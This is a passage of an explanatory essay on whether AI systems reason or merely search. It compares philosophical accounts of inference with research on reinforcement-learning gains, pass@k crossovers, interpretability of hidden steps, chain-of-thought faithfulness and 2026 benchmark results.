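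Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast such transitions with associations. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring "this is yellow" from "this is a banana". But if a strange experiment has made her associate Donald Trump's presidency with the eventual explosion of the sun, learning that the two are unrelated won't break the link. To break it, she has to encounter each thought repeatedly without the other.

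They argue that much inference is unconscious. Students who go through a humiliating initiation to join a fraternity tend to like it more than those who got in easily. If they were only associating the fraternity with the unpleasant experience, they should like it less. On the usual explanation, each student believes that he isn't stupid and that he would have been stupid to endure the initiation for a mediocre group, so he concludes that the group is excellent. The effect disappears in people who do think they are stupid, as one would expect if they lacked a premise of this inference.

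In another experiment, people read "if *p* then *q*" for two and a half seconds and then saw *p* for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to be aware of it. This made *q* easier to process. Seeing *q* instead did not make *p* easier to process. A simple association between *p* and *q* from reading them together would probably have worked in both directions.

The requirement that the rule be logical is awkward for good inferences such as "Apples are red, so apples are coloured", whose form, "*x* is Y, so *x* is Z", is not valid. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that this step is an inference only if the thinker also has the thought that if something is red, it is coloured. Otherwise it is an association, which she should lose if she repeatedly encounters one thought without the other. This prediction is testable, but the account conflicts with Brandom's view that grasping such connections directly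 is part of having the concept of red. The account also makes it hard to tell from behaviour whether a system has a rule, since they allow that a system with a built-in rule might rarely follow it because of constant breakdowns.

### General procedures and a lower bound for animals

Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* draws a broader distinction between computations that depend on particular contents and computations that don't. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a network that has learned to label a certain arrangement of pixels "dog", or to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", makes a content-specific transition. A general procedure works the same way whatever its inputs are about. Modus ponens is an example, but a general procedure need not be logical, and its inputs need not resemble sentences.

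Generality can't be sufficient for reasoning, because a program that sorts names alphabetically treats every list alike and doesn't reason about any of them. Requiring reasoning to be general throughout is also too strict. Millière and Buckner mention that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. People are also better at working out which cases could break a rule when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. Shea thinks human conceptual reasoning combines both kinds of computation.

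In 2019 Cameron Buckner proposed a minimum standard for inference that some animals could meet. According to Millière and Buckner, an animal can make a practical inference by sorting situations by similarity, using rich representations such as mental maps and rules of thumb that suit its environment. It doesn't need sentence-like representations or logical rules.

Melis describes a test with great apes that shows what such a standard might include. An ape sees a reward go behind a screen that hides two cups, but can't see which cup it goes into. The experimenter then removes the screen and shows that one cup is empty, and many apes immediately choose the other. They may be reasoning "this one or that one; not this one; so that one", or they may be updating a mental picture of where the food is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would count the ape's step as a bare inferential transition only if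 its representations had the right structure, whereas on Buckner's view a mental picture could be enough. This makes the boundary less definite, because a simple association can also carry over from one situation to a similar one.

### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. This sounds like support for the argument that efficient search is reasoning, but Chollet was concerned with a different kind of efficiency. Much simplified, a learner's score on a range of tasks is the average of

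(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the test situations go beyond what the learner was prepared for. If two learners start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent. Chollet divided by prior knowledge and experience because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by programming in the solution or supplying unlimited practice.

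Chollet's formula doesn't count the paths a system searches, and he deliberately left out computing time and energy. A system that learned a rule from three examples by testing a billion programs could therefore score well, while one that searched very selectively after ten million practice games could score badly. The formula is also hard to apply because it measures prior knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can calculate in general. It is a claim about how systems acquire skills, so it is more relevant to Wu's distinction between acquiring a concept and applying one than to whether a system reached a particular solution by reasoning.

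### Five cases

These standards give quite different verdicts on the following systems.

Ned Block imagined a machine, Blockhead, that would talk as sensibly as a person by looking up stored replies. He thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

An exhaustive maze solver tries the passages at each junction in a fixed order and turns back at dead ends until it reaches the exit.

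A route planner can guide its search better by scoring each partial route and extending the one with the lowest score. One common method adds the distance covered to the straight-line distance still to go. A route that has covered 4 km and ends 10 km from the destination scores 14, while one that has covered 6 km and ends 5 km away scores 11, so the planner extends the second one first. No road is shorter than a straight line, so a route's score is never more than its final length, and the first complete route to have the lowest score is a shortest one.

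A chess engine examines possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions, now often using a neural network trained on millions of games.

A person looking for a proof tries ideas, follows hunches, gives up on some of them, and then writes down steps that each follow from what came before.

| | Blockhead | Maze solver | Route planner | Chess engine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
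| Steps chosen because they lead to the goal | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Taking condition | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Bare inferential transitions | no | not as usually built | not as usually built | not as usually built | many |
| General computation | no | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Lower bound for animals | no | doubtful | doubtful | arguably | yes |
| Efficient learning of skills | no | no | no | slight | usually |

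Blockhead fails every test. Its lookup method is general in that it matches any string in the same way, but no general rule connects a remark to its reply. If the programmers changed the stored reply to the two premises about rain from "The streets are wet" to "The streets are dry", its other replies would stay the same.

A system can infer without searching efficiently. If we rewrote the maze solver with premises such as "if junction 3 is reachable, junction 7 is reachable" and built in modus ponens, it would make a bare inferential transition at every step but still visit the same junctions in the same wasteful order. Since Dawkins's program searched efficiently without inferring, inference and efficiency are independent.

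The verdicts on the taking condition assume that the machines have no beliefs and no awareness of what supports what. The route planner does rather well on Melis's weaker version of the condition, because it withdraws a route if it receives data that a road on it is closed, and the route it recommends depends on the map. It lacks the feeling of being right, but that feeling is not a reliable sign of good reasoning.

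Only the person clearly passes every test, but not everything she does is inference. A hunch may come from a stored association, and she may try several cases at random. The finished proof leaves out these steps. Although she found the proof by search, its inferences justify her belief in the result.

### Which differences matter

Newell and Simon discuss a puzzle in which a concept replaces nearly all of the search. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 32 tiles can cover it exactly if each tile covers two adjacent squares. Suppose we cut off two diagonally opposite corner squares. Can 31 tiles cover the remaining 62 squares?

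A program could try every arrangement. The full board, with no corners missing, has 12,988,816 different coverings, and there are many more partial arrangements that leave no room for another tile, so trying them all would take a person more than a lifetime. A person can instead notice that the two missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so however many tiles are placed, the numbers of uncovered squares of the two colours always differ by two, and a complete covering is impossible.

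Someone who tries arrangements treats two boards as different if a single tile has moved, while someone who counts colours treats all boards with ten tiles as the same, wherever the tiles are. The colours play no part in the rules, and the proof works just as well for a blank board if the solver imagines colouring it. The solver contributes a way of sorting squares that keeps the one difference that matters and ignores millions that don't. She can reuse it to see immediately that a board missing any two squares of the same colour can't be covered.

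A faster or better-guided search through arrangements would not have produced this proof. Newell and Simon allowed that finding it might still involve search, but through ways of representing the board instead of ways of covering it, and they said that almost nothing was known about how such a search would work. In a route planner, the designers have already chosen the representation. They decided that road lengths and the directions of one-way streets matter and that house colours don't, and the planner can't reconsider that when a driver asks for the prettiest way home.

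## How language models reach solutions

Training determines what a language model represents and how it gets from a problem to an answer, whereas the designers of a route planner choose what it represents. A language model's right answer may come from search, inference or stored information, and the search may have ended long before anyone asked the question.

### Where the search takes place

Developers search during training when they reward a model for right answers to problems a computer can check. In one common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each right answer 1 and each wrong one 0. Each answer then gets an advantage:

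advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The procedure adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

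A system can also search after training, by generating many separate answers and keeping one that passes a test. The weights stay fixed and earlier answers are not in the model's input, so they cannot improve later ones. Within a single chain of thought, a model can write out one approach, reach a contradiction and try another. The failed attempt remains in its input and can guide the next one, much as a person's crossed-out work does.

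Search during training can make later search unnecessary. A model that once needed thousands of attempts to solve a type of problem may now solve it on the first. It is no longer searching, but that doesn't show that it is inferring. It may have learned a general method, or only an association, as when a chess master recognises a familiar pattern on the board.

### One right answer in *k* attempts

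The usual measure of what a model can find by repeated sampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a set of problems, pass@k is the average over all of them. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | First problem, one attempt | Second problem, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
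|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| Trained model | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is thirty times as likely as the base model to be right on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 69 attempts because the trained model never solves the second problem.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they generate *n* answers, count the *c* right ones and estimate pass@*k* as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With one right answer out of four, the estimate for pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5, since half of the six possible pairs include the right answer.

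Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models beat their base models when given few attempts per problem, but fell behind when given many. They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

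A base model might also reach right answers by luck, so they read its solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 out of 25, at least one solution was sound. They then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log P(tokenₜ | problem and earlier tokens) )

*T* is the number of tokens in the solution. A perplexity of 2 means the geometric mean of the probabilities the base model gives the tokens is one half. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, like the solutions the base model tends to write.

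This test covered only two problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a rare but crucial step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.11. If the token that begins the key idea instead had a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would rise only to 1.13, even though the base model would almost never take that step.

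*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also supports Yue and colleagues' view, arguing on theoretical grounds that without exploration from outside, ordinary training of this kind can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. GRPO does need at least one right answer before it can reinforce anything. But containing a solution is a weak condition, since, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would spell out a correct one after an astronomical number of attempts. If a base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem, it seems odd to say that training it to succeed every time taught it nothing.

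Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every *k* they tried. So they think some kinds of training can add new ways of reasoning.

### How solid the crossings are

Some published crossings may be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compared nine publicly available trained models with their base models under the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and none did after a correction for testing several models at once.

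The length limit affects the result because base models tend to write longer answers and run out of tokens. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out in 31 per cent of its attempts, and its trained version, DeepScaleR, in 12 per cent. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves did not cross at this limit. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only the crossing at 32,000 had statistical support. Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set. Two trained models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two with 7 billion weights showed no statistically supported loss.

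The effect of training varied widely between problems. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, training improved results on the hard problems. The loss at large *k* came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems that the base model had sometimes solved but on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the trained model failed to finish most of these problems correctly.

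A crossing therefore shows that the model lost some solutions in training, but it doesn't show that its gains elsewhere come only from better sampling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this. It found that some problems a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite the gain. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that a crossing happens if and only if the losses reach far enough into the hardest problems the base model can solve.

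### Longer training and new steps

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough. The best-known evidence for this comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for much longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL extended the model's abilities on letter puzzles that its base model was bad at. It also reports that training in stages raised a model's success on a family of artificial problems to 100 per cent. But ProRL's model was one of the two that fell behind in Yang's test on competition mathematics, so gains on one kind of problem can come with losses on another.

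More training doesn't extend a model's range indefinitely either. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled this training up to a model with a trillion weights, found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

It is hard to tell whether a solution is new to a model if nobody can search its pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters and known rules for rewriting them. For example, if the rules allow "b" to expand to "dff", the model can also contract "dff" to "b". The pretraining text contained only long chains of these single steps. In the next stage, the model had to contract a string to one target letter. It earned a reward if its answer had the right format and ended with that letter, even if some steps were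 invalid.

The model could write only 256 tokens, and solutions to the harder problems were too long to fit when written one step at a time. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It did this by combining steps. Given rules that contract "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", it learned to go from "bae" straight to "a". It also learned to make two independent contractions at once, and reused these shortcuts on later problems.

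Retraining the model on only its own successful answers taught it to copy whatever those answers contained, including many invalid steps. GRPO also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Reliable shortcuts appeared only if the pretraining text had contained enough contractions in a row, and the same number scattered through the text did not produce them.

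Researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. After training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at four levels of difficulty, each with 40 problems, within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, a step that neither the demonstrations nor the training problems had required. The replacement is valid because xor is true only when its two inputs differ, so "Y xor Y" is always false. The model used this step correctly in seven of nine circuits.

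This is good evidence against the view that training only makes complete solutions more frequent. The shortcuts are made of old steps, but so is a mathematical lemma, and learning a lemma lets people do things they couldn't do before. However, the problems were hard because of the length limit. With more room to write, the starting model might have solved some of them one step at a time.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

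Another reply is that pass@k counts correct answers even when the model's reasoning was bad. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct. A smaller language model judged each chain several times.

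The base model in the study caught up with its trained version on the ordinary measure, but stayed clearly behind on the stricter one for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding a model for right answers alone could improve its reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, flawed reasoning does so 30 per cent of the time, and a fifth of the model's attempts are sound. The average score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. Sound attempts score 0.48 above this on average and flawed ones 0.12 below it, so training favours the sound ones. The argument fails when a shortcut gives the right answer more reliably than the model's attempts at sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues accept that training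 could then reinforce the shortcut. Even when the model got nearly all the easy training problems right, many of its right answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

The evidence is limited to a few models and to mathematics, and it depends on a judge whose verdicts were sometimes contradictory. The trained model showed no gain on a benchmark that included many physics problems. Yue and colleagues had read their base model's solutions to six hard AIME problems it solved, and found sound ones for five. That sample is too small to refute Wen and colleagues, but it suggests that a base model's successes at large *k* are not all luck.

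### Unwritten steps

A model could write a sound argument without depending on it, or take steps that it never writes down. Researchers look for these unwritten steps in the model's activations. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic took this work further in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

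The study looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to remove the effects of particular contexts. They then combined this average with the model's output vectors to get one direction per token at each layer. The directions that are strongly active at any moment usually account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

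When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts with one unstated step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

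The "spider" direction might already have contained some of the answer "8", in which case there would be no intermediate step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs.

The researchers found a similar result with rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". "Fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest in that order in successively later layers.

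One direction can also serve several operations. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 operations with various kinds of concept, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for small numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently or because the method finds the wrong directions for them.

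Other tasks didn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the difference between these tasks to that between planning a shopping trip and adjusting one's posture.

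The spider experiment gives no sign that the model generates several animals and tests them, so it seems to involve no search. It is evidence for a chain of states in which changing one state changes what follows. Such a chain is more than a single association between "spins webs" and "8", but each link could still be an association. If inference requires following a logical rule, calling this inference would take further evidence that the model follows one.

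### General rules and familiar subjects

Some small transformers learn rules that apply whatever the content. Millière and Buckner describe a model that Y. Wu and colleagues trained to work out the values of variables in simple programs. If a program sets *a* to 7, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, the model has to trace *c* back to 7. Early in training, it relied on shallow rules tied to particular content. Later it developed a mechanism that passes information from one assignment to the next, whatever the variables and values. Interventions on its activations confirmed that it used this mechanism.

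That model was trained only on such programs, whereas a language model also has a great deal of knowledge about the world. G. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that this knowledge, stored elsewhere in the model, can override it. For example, "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds" together imply that penguins can fly, but a model with a working circuit may still reject the conclusion because it is false.

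Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models share people's tendency to reason more accurately when the valid conclusion is also the believable one. The models were also less confident about problems that took people longer. If errors caused by believability show that models don't reason, they show the same about people. They do show that the answers depend on more than the general rule.

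Beckmann and Queloz reasonably conclude that one model can contain both general mechanisms and shallow heuristics, and they suggest asking which kind produces a particular answer. They also describe grokking, which a researcher discovered after accidentally leaving a training run going over a holiday. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but then it suddenly began to solve new ones. This change usually makes the network simpler inside, as one would expect if a rule replaces many memorised cases.

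### Altered puzzles and long ones

If a model solves a familiar puzzle by relying on a stored case, a small change to the puzzle should reveal this. Matej Zečević and colleagues used trick questions such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Someone who has only memorised that the two weigh the same will also say that two kilograms of feathers weigh the same as one kilogram of metal. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail on variations like this. Most of the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail. The method is still sound, because a person who reasons about weight can easily answer the changed question.

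*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, used progressively longer puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, to test models that write long chains of thought. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of discs, even when the prompt included the method. Near that point, the models also began to write less, although they had not reached their length limit.

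Alex Lawsen replied that the test did not separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to write out a long list of moves. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. The longest lists exceeded the models' output limits. Models did much better when asked for a program that would generate the moves. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution.

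The reply explains the failures on the impossible puzzles and the longest lists, but not those at around ten discs, where the list would have fitted. Occasional errors could explain these, since a model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly might do no better without a board in front of her. The experiment therefore shows that these models couldn't reliably carry out a simple procedure over many steps. This is a real limitation, but it doesn't show that they lacked the procedure.

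### What the written steps contribute

Millière and Buckner point out that the steps in a model's chain of thought may not depend on earlier steps the way the lines of a person's written proof do. In some experiments, the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right. Kaya Stechly and colleagues even found that models could do better after training on traces that were invalid or made no sense as solutions to the problem.

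The extra text may help by giving the model more computation. A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token, and it can solve some problems with many dependent steps by writing intermediate tokens but not in one pass. Those tokens could carry useful information without meaning to the model what they mean to a reader. If so, a chain of thought that reads like a search, with false starts and corrections, doesn't establish that the model searched the way the text describes.

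These results come from particular models and tasks, so they don't show that chains of thought never contribute to the answer. Wen and colleagues also found that sound chains became more common as their model improved. A direct test is to alter one written step and see whether the later steps and the answer change as the alteration requires. If they do, the text is part of how the model reached its answer; otherwise, the model may have relied on unwritten steps.

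### Scores and costs in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC grid puzzles, tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them. At the test's release in March 2026, the best models scored 0.5 per cent or less. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's input.

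The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. The same model produced both scores, so most of its failures under the standard harness can't have come from an inability to find the solutions. The higher score reflects the model and its software together, and it doesn't show how much of the work was trying actions and how much was drawing conclusions from the results.

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open math problems. AI systems had solved 2 of them on a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 across all attempts. Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so a model could not have recalled one, though it may have recalled methods from related proofs. The rise from 2 to 5 is consistent with extra attempts helping, as they do in pass@k. But a count of solved problems doesn't distinguish a lucky guess at a proof from an argument the model built step by step.

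The cost of finding a solution is a better guide to how much a system searched, at least after training. If each attempt costs £1 and 1 per cent of attempts succeed, a solution costs £100 on average, provided that checking is free. If 50 per cent succeed, it costs £2. The cheaper system searches less in use, but its developers may have paid for a much larger search during training. This is one reason Chollet's definition of intelligence takes account of experience, which a benchmark score leaves out.

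Using a lot of computation isn't evidence against inference, because reasoning need not be efficient. If a system writes a thousand attempts and one is a valid proof of an open problem, the search explains how that proof was found, but not how the model wrote several pages in which each line follows from the ones before. Random sampling of words would almost never produce such pages.
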